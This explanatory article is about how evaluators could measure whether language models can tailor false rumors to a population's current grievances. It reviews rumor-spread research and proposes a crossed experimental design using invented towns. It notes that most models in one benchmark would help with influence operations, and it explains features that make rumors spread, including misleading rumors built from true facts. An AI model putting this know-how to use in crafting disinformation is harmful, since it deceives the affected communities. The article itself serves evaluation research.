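# Measuring whether language models can tailor false rumors to a population's live grievances

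## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and write on request. For several years researchers have studied whether people could use these models to deceive the public, usually by having them write false news articles or political messages. A narrower concern is rumors aimed at a particular town or region. People there usually have a live grievance, meaning a complaint or fear about events that are still unfolding, such as a factory closure or a run of burglaries. They might be more receptive to a false claim that fits this grievance than to one unrelated to it.

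An evaluator, someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, wants to know whether a model, given a real population and its current worries, can write false claims that those people would accept and repeat. The question is hard to answer because most tests observe only what the model writes, not whether people accept and repeat it.

### Rumor, misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that passes from person to person. In *Rumors Have Rules*, Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird (2023) describe how residents of Bellingham, Washington, found small pits in their car windshields in the spring of 1954. Some blamed vandals, while others wondered about sand fleas or cosmic rays, and then about fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were reporting the same damage. Drivers were noticing dings they had previously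 overlooked, so the reports could spread without anyone lying. Spiro and Starbird like the word "rumor" because officials can use it before anyone has established whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the people who spread it. In May 2023, several news outlets, relying on an AI-generated image, reported an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened, and the US stock market briefly dipped. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its example of misinformation.

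Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election as the century's most famous case, in which hundreds of people worked to widen existing divisions in American society. Propaganda is a broader term for organized attempts to sway mass opinion, whether with true or false statements. In its account of an experiment, the research institute Stanford HAI lists theses from real covert propaganda, including the claim that Western sanctions caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

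A single text can fall under several of these headings. An operator who knowingly plants a false claim in a town is spreading disinformation, but a resident who repeats it to a neighbor in good faith is spreading misinformation, and by then the claim is also a rumor. This kind of test fixes in advance that the claim is false and that its author means to deceive, but leaves open what residents do with it.

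### The basic tools

Suppose researchers run a survey experiment in Eastmere, an invented town where the tap water has run brown since spring and many residents distrust the water company. They recruit 1,000 residents and randomly assign half to read a false claim about the water (the treatment group) and half not to (the control group). Everyone then rates whether the claim is true, and afterwards the researchers tell everyone that it is false. If 20 percent of the control group and 32 percent of the treatment group accept the claim, the treatment effect is 12 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, reading the claim is the only systematic difference between the groups. Stanford HAI describes a variant in which researchers first asked each respondent about four randomly chosen propaganda theses without showing any article, and used the answers as control data. They then showed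 respondents articles written by a person or a model.

A result also needs a baseline for comparison. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, asked 27,000 people in 27 European countries to rate headlines about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Respondents rated 34 percent of the fake headlines as mostly or completely real, which is less alarming given that they rated only 57 percent of the real ones that way. The relevant baseline for measuring what AI contributes is human writing. That difference was small, at 47 percent for AI-written headlines and 44 percent for human-written ones, counting real and fake together.

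Human respondents are slow and expensive, so researchers often have one model grade another model's text. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores how believable a claim would feel from 0 to 1 and gives a yes or no on whether people would be likely to share it. The researchers' system uses those scores to select which false narratives to keep. The prompt tells the judge model to rate claims as an average online reader would, which is a serious limitation here because an average online reader has no feelings about Eastmere's water. A judge model's score is at best a prediction of how people would react, and it is weak evidence until someone checks it against the reactions of the people concerned.

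### Three levels of testing

Weidinger and colleagues sort safety tests into three layers. Capability tests measure the AI system by itself, mainly its output. Human interaction tests measure what happens to people who use the system or read what it produces. Systemic impact tests measure effects on whole societies, economies or institutions. Evaluators can work at all three layers at once, and each layer adds context that the previous one lacks.

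Their worked example is misinformation. The rate of false output is a poor guide to harm, since a realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false but will mislead hardly anyone. They therefore propose that capability tests also measure the output's credibility and social relevance. Credibility depends on a reader's prior beliefs, knowledge and trust in the source, so evaluators also need experiments with people to see whether the text deceives or persuades them. At the level of society, an evaluator could track trust in the news media or the amount of synthetic content in circulation, but these effects take time and wide use to appear, so nobody can measure them before a system's release.

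Each level has its own weakness. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a tightly controlled experiment gives good evidence about causes, but its results may not carry over to ordinary life, and that a small experiment can miss an effect that matters once millions of people are exposed. They also reviewed the safety tests they knew of up to October 2023 and found few tests of human interaction or systemic impact. Researchers still use the scheme, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates it with the same warning that capability tests give early signs of harm but not sufficient evidence of it.

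For Eastmere, a capability test would have a model write claims about the water and a judge score them. A test of human interaction would show the claims to residents. A test of systemic impact would track a claim's effects as it spreads through the town. Since no responsible researcher would release a false rumor, that evidence has to come from rumors other people have started.

### Six premises

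The argument that language models are dangerous because they can write rumors that fit local anger contains at least six separate claims, though people who worry about this ability tend to state it in one step.

1. Models agree to write such claims.
2. Local readers find the text credible.
3. Fitting the text to its audience makes it work better.
4. People pass it on.
5. The model adds to what human operators already achieve.
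6. Laboratory scores predict what happens outside.

Suppose that an operator with no ties to Eastmere wants a false story about the town's brown water. If every model within reach refuses to write it, the attempt ends. If a model complies but puts the waterworks on the wrong side of the river, residents will suspect an outsider. If the story gets every street right but does no better than a stock tale of poisoned water already told in a hundred towns, tailoring it added nothing. Residents might believe the story but not repeat it, or they might repeat it eagerly, but no more eagerly than the stories a local crank has been posting cheaply since April. Finally, the story might do well on all these counts in a survey but fade within a day in the town itself because the water company publishes its test results. Something similar happened in 1954, when, as Spiro and Starbird recount, the windshield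 rumors faded quickly once scientists and local authorities had refuted the main theories.

The argument as a whole is less certain than any one of its six premises. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and the remaining 74 percent is not the chance that models are safe. The premises together support a narrower conclusion, that the ability to fit false rumors to a grievance is itself dangerous and that the available tests can detect it. Even if fitting text to an audience were useless, models might be dangerous in this area because they can produce generic falsehoods with little effort. And if laboratory scores turned out to predict nothing, the danger could still exist but would be unmeasured.

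### Where the worry came from

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Researchers had already used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce credible-sounding news articles from a single sentence of a *New York Times* story, according to the literature review in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024). CSET's 2021 report tied the concern to particular audiences. OpenAI had given CSET's researchers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and they tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

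GPT-3 did best at producing many short messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It also did well at expanding a headline into a story, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles to suit a different point of view. It could easily imitate the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. The remaining two tasks are the most relevant to tailoring rumors to a population. In one, a person working with the model could, within minutes, write credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups. In the other, the team tried to change people's views on foreign policy. After respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and humans selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* reports that the survey sampled 1,171 Americans.

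The sanctions result is striking but limited. A doubling could mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80 percent. The respondents were also judging arguments about foreign policy, not living in one place and judging a false claim about something that was happening to them. CSET wrote that it was unclear how potential followers would respond to the conspiracy narratives, and Vice reported that the researchers had not tested these on the public, for ethical reasons. The report does show that models can customize language for specific groups, and later authors sometimes cite it for this, but a customized message is not necessarily more effective.

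CSET described its results as a low-end estimate of what such systems could do and said it had shown the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of large-scale automated deception. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's judgment that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind the 2016 campaign. The models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-3, so the flaws CSET found in GPT-3's prose matter little now, but better models do not fill the gaps in the evidence about readers.

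### Whether any test uses rumor theory

Psychologists have studied since the 1940s why some rumors spread. Their best-known rule is that a rumor is stronger when the subject matters more to people and the facts are less clear. As of December 2026, no published test appears to have language models write claims for a given population and then check whether those claims meet the conditions under which rumors spread, though several studies come close in different ways.

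*A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (2020) turns the psychologists' rule into a score, but it scores rumors rather than language models, and it predates tests of model-written rumors. Spiro and Starbird offer a fuller checklist, which includes uncertainty, trust in officials, novelty and emotional pull. They built it to guide their own research on fast-moving events and later adapted it for election officials who were unsure when and how to address false claims.

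Other researchers have used models to stand in for the public. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), 15 copies of a model passed a message down a line, as in the game of telephone. The models preserved the content more accurately than people do, and they tended to lengthen the message where people shorten it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the exercise without instructing the models to be accurate, to find out how much of the pattern came from the instructions. *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025) set how willing each simulated person was to accept rumors and found that rumors spread less when that willingness was lower, which is close to what the researchers had built in. An evaluator cannot learn from these studies how a human population would receive a rumor that a model had written for it.

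Tests of models as authors have a different gap. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) had six models adapt six false narratives to chosen target groups, but the narratives came from a fixed list unconnected to those groups' worries at the time. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) draws on more than 2,100 real operations by authoritarian states and adds new claims every week. It found that most of the 17 models it covers would help at least some of the time. It measures whether models cooperate and how harmful their output is, but not how readers react.

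*Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* (Hou, 2025) examines the reactions of real readers. Hou classified 11,942 comments that Chinese internet users had written about AI-generated rumors, such as the supposed collapse of the Hanging Monastery, and found that 90.5 percent showed quick or emotional reactions and little careful reasoning. The classification uses a general theory of persuasion, and the study does not score any language model. The 90.5 percent figure also does not measure belief, because many of the emotional comments came from people who knew that the story was fake and wanted its author punished.

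*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a recent survey of the field by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), mentions persuasive effect as one way to evaluate false content. But its table of standard metrics covers detection accuracy, evidence quality, the success of attacks on detection systems, and running costs. It has no entry for whether readers believe or repeat a claim.

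## What makes a rumor spread

The rule that a rumor needs an important subject and unclear facts dates from the Second World War. Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, and his co-author Leo Postman published it in 1946 and called it the basic law of rumor. They wrote it as a formula:

R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is how much the subject matters to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence is. The ~ means "varies with", so the formula describes a pattern rather than exact amounts. *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* traces the formula to two assumptions, that people work to find meaning in events and that, when something important is unclear, they find some of that meaning by retelling rumors.

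Allport and Postman thought ambiguity arises when facts are missing, but also when people distrust the news or will not accept what it reports, according to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II ‘Rumor Clinics’ Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. Even if Eastmere's water company published test results every morning, the matter would still be ambiguous to residents who think the company fakes them.

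### What multiplication implies

Allport and Postman multiplied the two factors because they held that there is no rumor when either is zero. Suppose someone scores three matters in Eastmere from 0 to 10 on each factor.

| Matter | Importance | Ambiguity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the tap water is brown | 8 | 6 | 48 | 14 |
| Whether the school will close on Friday, which the head teacher has confirmed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
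| Why the water company repainted its vans | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The brown water ranks first under both rules. Under multiplication, the other two matters produce no rumor, because parents care a great deal about the school but already have the answer, and nobody cares about the vans. Under addition, each would produce more than half as much rumor as the water does.

Multiplication also makes the effect of one factor depend on the other. If a trusted laboratory reduces the ambiguity about the water from 6 to 3, the product falls by half, from 48 to 24, while the sum falls only from 14 to 11. So a false claim about something people are angry about will not spread if they consider the facts settled.

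The formula is hard to test because it multiplies importance by ambiguity, and multiplication needs scales with a true zero. Surveys often use a scale from 1 to 7. On that scale, a rumor that scores 7 on importance and 1 on ambiguity has a higher product than one that scores 3 and 2 (7 against 6). If the researchers number the same scale from 0 to 6, the products become 0 and 2, so the order reverses even though no respondent has changed an answer. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, wrote that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, though he accepted that the formula includes the important variables.

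### Objections to the law

Allport and Postman adapted the law from work the psychologist Douglas McGregor published in 1938 on what influences people's predictions, not from data on rumors. Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* gives a different history, in which the law followed their analysis of 1,100 wartime rumors. Even if that history is right, the analysis could not have confirmed the law, because a collection of rumors contains only subjects that produced rumors. A test would also need important, ambiguous subjects that produced none.

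Importance is hard to measure, and findings on how it affects the spread of rumors conflict. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (1955), Schachter and Burdick planted a rumor in a girls' school after the principal had abruptly removed four students from class. The rumor linked the four to missing examinations. Where confusion was widespread, girls spread the rumor and speculated far more when the issue was important to them. But according to the survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017), Scanlon (1977) and Jaeger and colleagues (1980) found that people more often spread the rumors they considered least important. Boredom might explain some of this. Shibutani noted that when nobody urgently needs accurate information, people often pass on stories for entertainment, openly calling them rumors and not believing them.

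In 1953 the psychologist A. Chorus added the listener's critical sense, c, which works against the other two factors:

R ~ (i × a) / c

If c rises from 1 to 2 in Eastmere, the score for the brown water falls from 48 to 24. Because the score is divided by c, skepticism can never reduce it to zero. Later papers sometimes reverse this effect by mistake. *Eight-Element Communication Model for Internet Health Rumors* prints critical ability as a third multiplier, which would mean that skeptical people spread more rumors.

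Shibutani's comparison of many historical cases suggests that critical sense and importance are linked, although Chorus's version treats them as separate. Shibutani concluded that people weigh reports carefully when excitement is mild, but that in a catastrophe or a mob they accept whatever fits the prevailing mood. An event that raises i may therefore also lower c. If so, a survey of Eastmere's skepticism on a quiet day would overstate how well the town would resist a rumor in a crisis.

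### What people repeated in wartime

The law also leaves out emotion, which stands out in wartime collections of rumors. Robert Knapp, a teaching fellow in psychology at Harvard, helped edit the Boston "rumor clinic", a newspaper column that collected and debunked rumors. He sorted them into pipe dreams, which express a wish; bogies, which express a fear; and wedge-drivers, which express hostility and set groups against each other. According to Smithsonian magazine, Allport and Postman reported that of 1,000 rumors from the summer of 1942, 65.9 percent expressed hostility, 25.4 percent fear and 2 percent wishes, while 6.7 percent fitted none of the types.

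These percentages are less informative than they look. In The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*, Knapp explained that readers mailed rumors in and the editors chose among them. Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip* recounts that magazine articles about the clinic asked the public for "wild, damaging, morale-eroding stories", so a reader with a cheerful rumor had little reason to send it in. The percentages are also based on counts of distinct rumors, not on how far each one spread. Hostile rumors might have been common because people invented more of them, even if each was no more likely to spread than a hopeful one.

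The US Office of War Information's *Rumours in Wartime* (1943) analyzed a larger collection, 4,500 rumors from 11 months, and reached a similar ranking, with hostile rumors again the most numerous. The agency's staff compared rumors with enemy propaganda and found little relation between the two. Many hostile rumors began inside the United States as symptoms of domestic problems, and enemy propagandists then tried to spread them further. Factual denials did little to stop them, because as soon as someone exposed one rumor, another expressing the same hatred replaced it. The agency concluded that people with a strong hatred would believe and repeat any rumor that expressed it. If that is right, the grievance matters more than the particular claim, and an outsider needs little ingenuity to find a claim that fits.

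The early work closest to testing this concerned rationing. Floyd Allport, Gordon's brother, tried twelve false rumors on 537 residents of Syracuse, New York. According to Time's *Who Believes Rumors?*, 45 percent believed that a prominent official had three cars and a large underground tank of gasoline for personal use, while 13 percent believed that tankers were dumping gasoline at sea. As Shibutani summarizes Allport's 1945 paper with Milton Lepkin, people tended to accept such stories if they thought rationing unfair or unnecessary, if the shortages had inconvenienced them, or if they had no close friends or relatives in combat zones.

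That is the pattern to expect if people more readily accept false claims that fit a live grievance, but it is only a correlation. People who resented rationing may have been quicker to believe bad news about the government in general, and only a comparison with rumors on other subjects could rule that out. Repetition may also explain the pattern. Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *10 Factors That Shape a Rumor’s Capacity for Online Virality*, note that in Allport and Lepkin's data the best predictor of belief was how often a person had already heard the rumor. People who resented rationing probably talked to others who did, and so heard the rumors more often.

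### Rumor as improvised news

Allport and Postman also ran laboratory experiments in which one person described a picture to the next, who told another, and so on. The accounts grew shorter and less accurate. Shibutani thought this was the wrong model for most real rumors. He argued that when people want news about a situation and official sources supply too little of it or have lost their trust, they pool what they know and work out an explanation together, which he called improvised news. This is more likely when censorship cuts the supply of news or an approaching decision raises the demand for it.

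People improvise rumors from what they already take for granted. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War had expected no resistance and were shocked when the Belgian army used guerrilla tactics. They interpreted the tactics through their ideas about the French irregular fighters of 1870, and rumors developed among them that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder.

The theory implies that rumors should surge when official news stops. UCI News' *During crisis, exposure to conflicting information is linked to stress* describes a lockdown on a university campus. A researcher named Jones coded the rumors on Twitter over five hours that included the lockdown. People produced and reposted the most rumors during a 90-minute gap in messages from campus staff. The timing supports Shibutani, but students were also frightened during the gap. Observers have reported the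 same association in many events, from floods to elections, but uncertainty and fear rose together in most of them. The evidence that uncertainty by itself causes rumors is therefore weaker than the theory's reputation suggests.

Whether people hear a rumor depends partly on whether they have a stake in it. Shibutani cites a study of a housing project where a rumor spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard it, compared with 28 percent of the others. A rumor could therefore be widespread among the people it concerns but look insignificant in a survey of the whole town.

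Shibutani also wrote that propagandists find it hard to spread the story they want, because its content keeps changing until it is plausible to the target group. They had apparently done better by exploiting rumors already in circulation or staging events that made them credible. He added that publicists' boasts of successful rumor campaigns are hard to assess without independent evidence. If he is right about how rumors change, a rating of the text a model wrote applies only to the rumor's first version, since residents may be repeating something different a week later. Researchers disagree about how much rumors change, however. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in the rumor they planted, and the sociologist Theodore Caplow found that many reports among American soldiers in the Pacific became more accurate as they spread, partly because the men checked what they heard.

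### Anxiety and belief

In 1991 the psychologist Ralph Rosnow revised the basic law to account for emotion. He proposed that people pass on rumors to explain events and to cope with anxiety and uncertainty. His version has four factors: personal anxiety, general uncertainty, belief in the rumor, and how relevant its outcome is to the person. He also held that people usually prefer to pass on rumors they find credible, but check plausibility less when very anxious.

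The experiments behind the claim about anxiety are small. *Anxiety and Rumor* (Anthony, 1973) used a personality questionnaire to classify four groups of eight people as anxious or calm. Anthony then told one member of each group, chosen for their social ties, a rumor on a topic relevant to that group. The anxious groups passed the rumor on more. The importance of the topics does not seem to explain the difference, since the groups' ratings of it did not differ significantly. But people within a group hear the rumor from each other, so the experiment is closer to four independent observations than to 32. Anxious people may also differ from calm people in other ways, such as how much they talk.

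In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) created anxiety experimentally. They asked 24 students to retake an examination orally. While waiting, half watched a classmate fail and the other half went over easy sample questions. The anxious students repeated rumors more eagerly, which suggests that temporary anxiety is enough to make people more willing to spread them. With 12 students in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

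It is also unclear whether frightening rumors spread more than comforting ones. Walker and Beckerle's students repeated rumors that increased anxiety just as often as rumors that reduced it. But in Walker and Bruce Blaine's 1991 field experiment, *The virulence of dread rumors*, rumors about feared outcomes spread more than rumors about hoped-for ones. In Jagiello and Hills's *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), people received balanced information about a topic that either did or did not inspire dread, and each wrote a message for the next person in a chain. The messages about dreaded topics became more negative as they passed along the chain. This gives some support to the idea that fear shapes what people repeat, though the participants had to pass something on.

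The most careful evidence comes from *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2006), which studied rumors after a college student died suddenly of meningitis and rumors during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. Most earlier researchers had compared different people, asking whether anxious people spread more rumors than calm people. Pezzo and Beckstead mainly compared different rumors heard by the same person. In Eastmere, this would mean asking whether a resident is more likely to repeat the rumor that worries them most than one that hardly worries them. This method prevents a person's general talkativeness from producing the result.

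In both events people were much more likely to repeat the rumors they believed. How anxious a rumor made them typically had no overall effect, but belief made the most difference for the rumors that caused the most anxiety. Rosnow's theory implies the opposite, that very anxious people care less about plausibility. People seem to have been fairly careful about the claims that frightened them most. In the sniper study, general anxiety about the situation, as distinct from anxiety about a particular rumor, did make people spread rumors more.

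Two later studies from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that belief links anxiety to the spread of rumors. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis* studied a rumor about rinsing the mouth with salt water among middle-aged and older people, and found that anxiety influenced its spread partly through how much people believed it. *People with High Perceived Infectability Are More Likely to Spread Rumors* reports a similar role for trust in the rumor among people who thought they caught infections easily. Its data are self-reported and were collected at a single point in time, so they cannot show that worry came before belief.

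Belief therefore has the best support of the three psychological factors, but none of these studies assigned belief at random, so some people may have become more convinced of a rumor by repeating it. There is moderate evidence that anxiety increases rumor transmission in general, but only weak evidence that a more frightening rumor will travel further. An evaluator who gave a model credit for frightening text alone would be relying on the weakest of these findings.

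### The ten-factor framework

In September 2022, seven weeks before the US midterm elections, the Election Integrity Partnership combined much of this research into one framework. The Partnership was a research coalition led by the University of Washington and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Starbird, Spiro and three colleagues listed ten factors that affect a rumor's potential to spread, and turned them into questions for election officials and for analysts. The analysts' version, Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues' *Rumor Risk Assessment for Crisis Communicators* (2022), includes questions about whether the rumor uses a common election trope and whether people can add their own photographs.

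In 1954, drivers around Seattle came to suspect that nuclear fallout had pitted their windshields. This rumor shows how the factors work, and Spiro and Starbird discuss seven of them in relation to it. The entries below for familiarity, network position and manipulation are inferences from their account.

| Factor | What helps a rumor spread | Seattle, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Facts are missing or keep changing | Nobody knew what caused the pits or how dangerous fallout was |
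| Low trust in official sources | People doubt the media or the authorities | Trust was apparently high, which helped to end the rumor |
| Significance | The claim would affect outcomes people care about | Fallout would have threatened everyone |
| Familiarity | People have heard the claim, or one like it, before | People already worried about nuclear weapons |
| Compelling evidence | There is something to see, or a witness | Drivers could see the pits on their own cars |
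| Emotional appeal | The claim causes fear, anger or laughter | Nuclear fears, and damage to property |
| Novelty | The claim contains something new | Mass car ownership and hydrogen bombs were both recent |
| Participation | People can add to the story themselves | Anyone could inspect a windshield and report it |
| Position in the social network | Well-connected people start it or pick it up | It went from Bellingham to nearby towns, then to Seattle |
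| Manipulation | Fake or coordinated accounts push it | No sign of any |

Starbird and colleagues argue that the strongest rumors are both familiar and novel. Their example combines a claim familiar to many voters, that ballots were discarded, with a new detail, such as the particular ditch where someone supposedly found them. The familiar part makes the rumor plausible, and the new detail gives people a reason to share it. They add that people often forward a rumor they do not fully believe if it matches their sense of how the world works.

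The framework fits Seattle well, but this is weak support for it, because Spiro and Starbird chose a famous rumor and scored it decades later, knowing that it had spread. They also use the factors to explain both its rise and its collapse, and with ten factors, some will fit almost any outcome. Their other example, the COVID-19 pandemic, scores high on every factor. That helps to explain why the pandemic produced so many rumors, but not why only a few of them reached millions of people. The list also has no weights, so an analyst cannot use it to judge whether, for instance, strong evidence makes up for low novelty. Later researchers have adapted such factors into scoring schemes, but these need separate evidence that their scores match recorded spread.

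For a test of language models, the list is useful mainly because it separates the text from its surroundings. A writer can control how familiar, novel and emotional a claim is, what evidence it offers and how easily readers can join in. Uncertainty and distrust depend mostly on the town, and the last two factors depend on who distributes the claim. So the same text could spread widely in Eastmere in the week the water turns brown and not at all a year later, without any change in the ability of the model that wrote it.

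### Accurate evidence and false frames

The pits in Seattle's windshields were real, but the explanation for them was wrong. Starbird's recent research suggests that many misleading rumors have this form. She now studies how rumors arise from evidence and frames together. A frame is the set of ideas people use to decide what a piece of evidence means. In a University of Washington (2026) article, she says that people are not only misled by false facts but also "misled through faulty frames".

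Gettysburg Connection, a local news site, gives an example from Arizona in 2020. Before the election, Donald Trump and his allies repeatedly alleged that it would be rigged. On voting day, some voters noticed that the Sharpie pens election officials had given them were bleeding through the ballot paper. Voters who already expected fraud wrongly concluded that officials would not count their ballots.

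In *What is going on?* (2025), Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron measured how common this was in tweets from November 8 and 9, 2022, about the midterm election in Arizona, where some voting machines had malfunctioned. They sampled 479 of 1.8 million tweets, including heavily quoted tweets, comments on them, and a random set for comparison. Three trained coders recorded the evidence in each tweet and how the user interpreted it.

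Among heavily quoted tweets, 82 percent offered evidence, compared with 45 percent of random ones. Of the tweets about how officials were running the election, 94 percent contained a frame, but only about 39 percent stated it explicitly. The most common frame, in 78 percent of cases, was that the election lacked integrity, while 12 percent portrayed it as sound. Influential accounts tended to be less explicit than others. They might post an accurate report of a broken machine without commenting on its cause, and their followers would then allege fraud in the comments. The researchers describe this as call-and-response.

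In 27 percent of comments, people countered the frame of the tweet they were quoting, and in 17 percent they escalated it, for example from a badly run election to a stolen one. These percentages do not describe rumors in general, because the sample covers two days in one state and deliberately includes many prominent tweets. The sample does show that a misleading rumor can spread widely when much of its evidence is accurate.

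A test that looks only for false statements can miss a rumor built from true ones. Suppose a model writes that Eastmere's water has been brown since spring, that the company's director sold a house in April, and that residents should draw their own conclusions. If both facts are true, an evaluator who checks each sentence will find nothing false, but residents who already distrust the company might conclude that the director knew the water was poisoned and fled. Because the text never states this false claim, the evaluator would have to ask residents what they thought the text meant to detect it.

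## What counts as tailoring a rumor to a grievance

Health communication researchers do not agree on what "tailoring" means. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) collected 28 definitions of it, along with 16 of "personalization". Some researchers use the word only for messages adapted to groups, while others use it only for messages adapted to one individual and call the group version targeting. A study of sun protection, *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, quotes a definition that would exclude a rumor adapted to a town, because it requires a tailored message to aim at "one specific person" and draw on an individual assessment.

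For testing rumors, a more useful definition of tailoring is fitting a message to one audience so that it works better on that audience than on others. Here the audience is the population of a place, and the message has to fit that population's live grievance. Because the definition compares audiences, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a message is tailored. A claim may draw heavily on local anger and still be no more convincing to residents than to strangers.

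Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, scored texts without that comparison. Sixteen models wrote 17,280 texts in ten languages, some aimed at European conservatives, some at urban residents and some at no particular group. Three other models graded how well each text fitted its group, from 0 to 3. No conservatives or urban residents read the texts, so the grades show whether a text looks to a model as if it was written for conservatives, but not whether conservatives find it more convincing.

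### What tailoring is confused with

A high plausibility rating in Eastmere, the invented town with brown tap water, could have at least four causes besides tailoring. The text may be well written, in which case readers anywhere would rate it highly. Its subject may be topical. If tap water has been in the national news, a claim about it will interest people in every town, whether or not it touches on Eastmere's complaint. The text may name Eastmere's streets and officials, which makes a stock story look local without changing its content. Or Eastmere's residents may believe most of what they read.

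Place names are the easiest of these to mistake for tailoring. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected claims that fact-checkers had found false, turned them into 440 templates with gaps for countries, cities or politicians, and filled the gaps with names from 195 countries. Every country gets the same stories, whatever people there are worried about, which suits the study's purpose of comparing how readily models write falsehoods about different countries. Khan and colleagues also note that a new name can make a claim true or senseless. Two of them checked 50 of the resulting prompts and agreed that two could be read as true.

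### The crossed design

Ecologists have a similar problem when testing whether plants are adapted to their home region. A plant may grow well at home because it is vigorous, or because the soil there is good for all plants. So they run a reciprocal transplant experiment, growing plants from each region in every region. The equivalent for rumors is a crossed design, in which residents of both town A and town B read texts made for A and texts made for B.

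Town A is Eastmere, and town B is another invented town, where people are angry that the hospital is losing its maternity ward. A model writes one text for each town. Researchers randomly assign residents of both towns to read one of the two texts and rate its plausibility from 0 to 100. All ratings for these towns, including the averages below, are invented.

| | Readers in A | Readers in B |
|---|---|---|
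| Text written for A | 58 | 46 |
| Text written for B | 44 | 54 |

Text A does 12 points better at home than away, and text B does 10 points better. The tailoring gain is the average of the two:

((58 − 46) + (54 − 44)) / 2 = 11 points

To see why this removes the quality of the writing and the credulity of the readers, suppose that each rating is a sum. It consists of the text's general quality (q), the town's general credulity (c), and a bonus (g) if the text and the town match:

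58 = q(A) + c(A) + g

46 = q(A) + c(B)

44 = q(B) + c(A)

54 = q(B) + c(B) + g

Adding the two matched ratings and subtracting the two mismatched ones cancels every q and c, leaving 2g = 22, so g is 11. The same equations show that text A is 3 points better than text B in general and that town A is 1 point more credulous than town B.

An evaluator who tested both texts only in Eastmere would have compared 58 with 44 and reported a gain of 14 points, 3 of which come from better writing. An evaluator who tested only text A, in both towns, would have reported 12 points, 1 of which comes from more trusting readers. Biologists use both kinds of comparison, and *Local adaptation and rapid evolution of aphids in response to genetic interactions* cites an argument that comparing within a single site gives stronger evidence. With all four ratings, both methods give an average of 11 points, since the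 differences within the towns are 14 and 8.

The sum is only an assumption. If people in Eastmere rated everything close to 100, a matched text could score only slightly higher, so the gain would look small however well the text fitted their grievance.

With 200 readers for each of the four ratings and a standard deviation of 25 among individual ratings, the gain has a standard error of 25 / √200, or about 1.8 points. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 7.5 to 14.5. The interval covers only chance differences between readers. Another text by the same model, or another pair of towns, might give a very different result.

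Experiments on plants suggest that the choice of test sites matters a lot. In *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?*, Bucharova, Durka and colleagues (2017) analyzed data on six grassland species grown in four German gardens. Within individual gardens, local plants clearly beat all the others for only one species, in two gardens, and for three species a foreign plant beat the local one in at least one garden. Averaged over all species and gardens, however, local plants grew significantly better. Bucharova and colleagues conclude that a single site can show only what grows best at that site. Likewise, a test in Eastmere and one other town is evidence about those two towns, and a claim about what a model can do in general needs many towns and several texts for each.

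### What the controls add

A gain of 11 points could mean that fitting the text to a town helped it there or hurt it elsewhere. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used an experiment that can distinguish these effects. Participants read charity appeals that matched their age, sex, politics and religiosity, appeals that matched someone quite different, and generic appeals. In the second of two studies, they rated the persuasiveness of a model's matched appeals at 4.93 out of 7, its generic appeals at 4.94 and its mismatched appeals at 4.55, so the whole gap between matched and mismatched appeals came from the mismatch. In the same study, though, matched appeals raised more in donations than generic ones when human and model appeals were pooled. A crossed design therefore needs a generic text and preferably more than one outcome measure.

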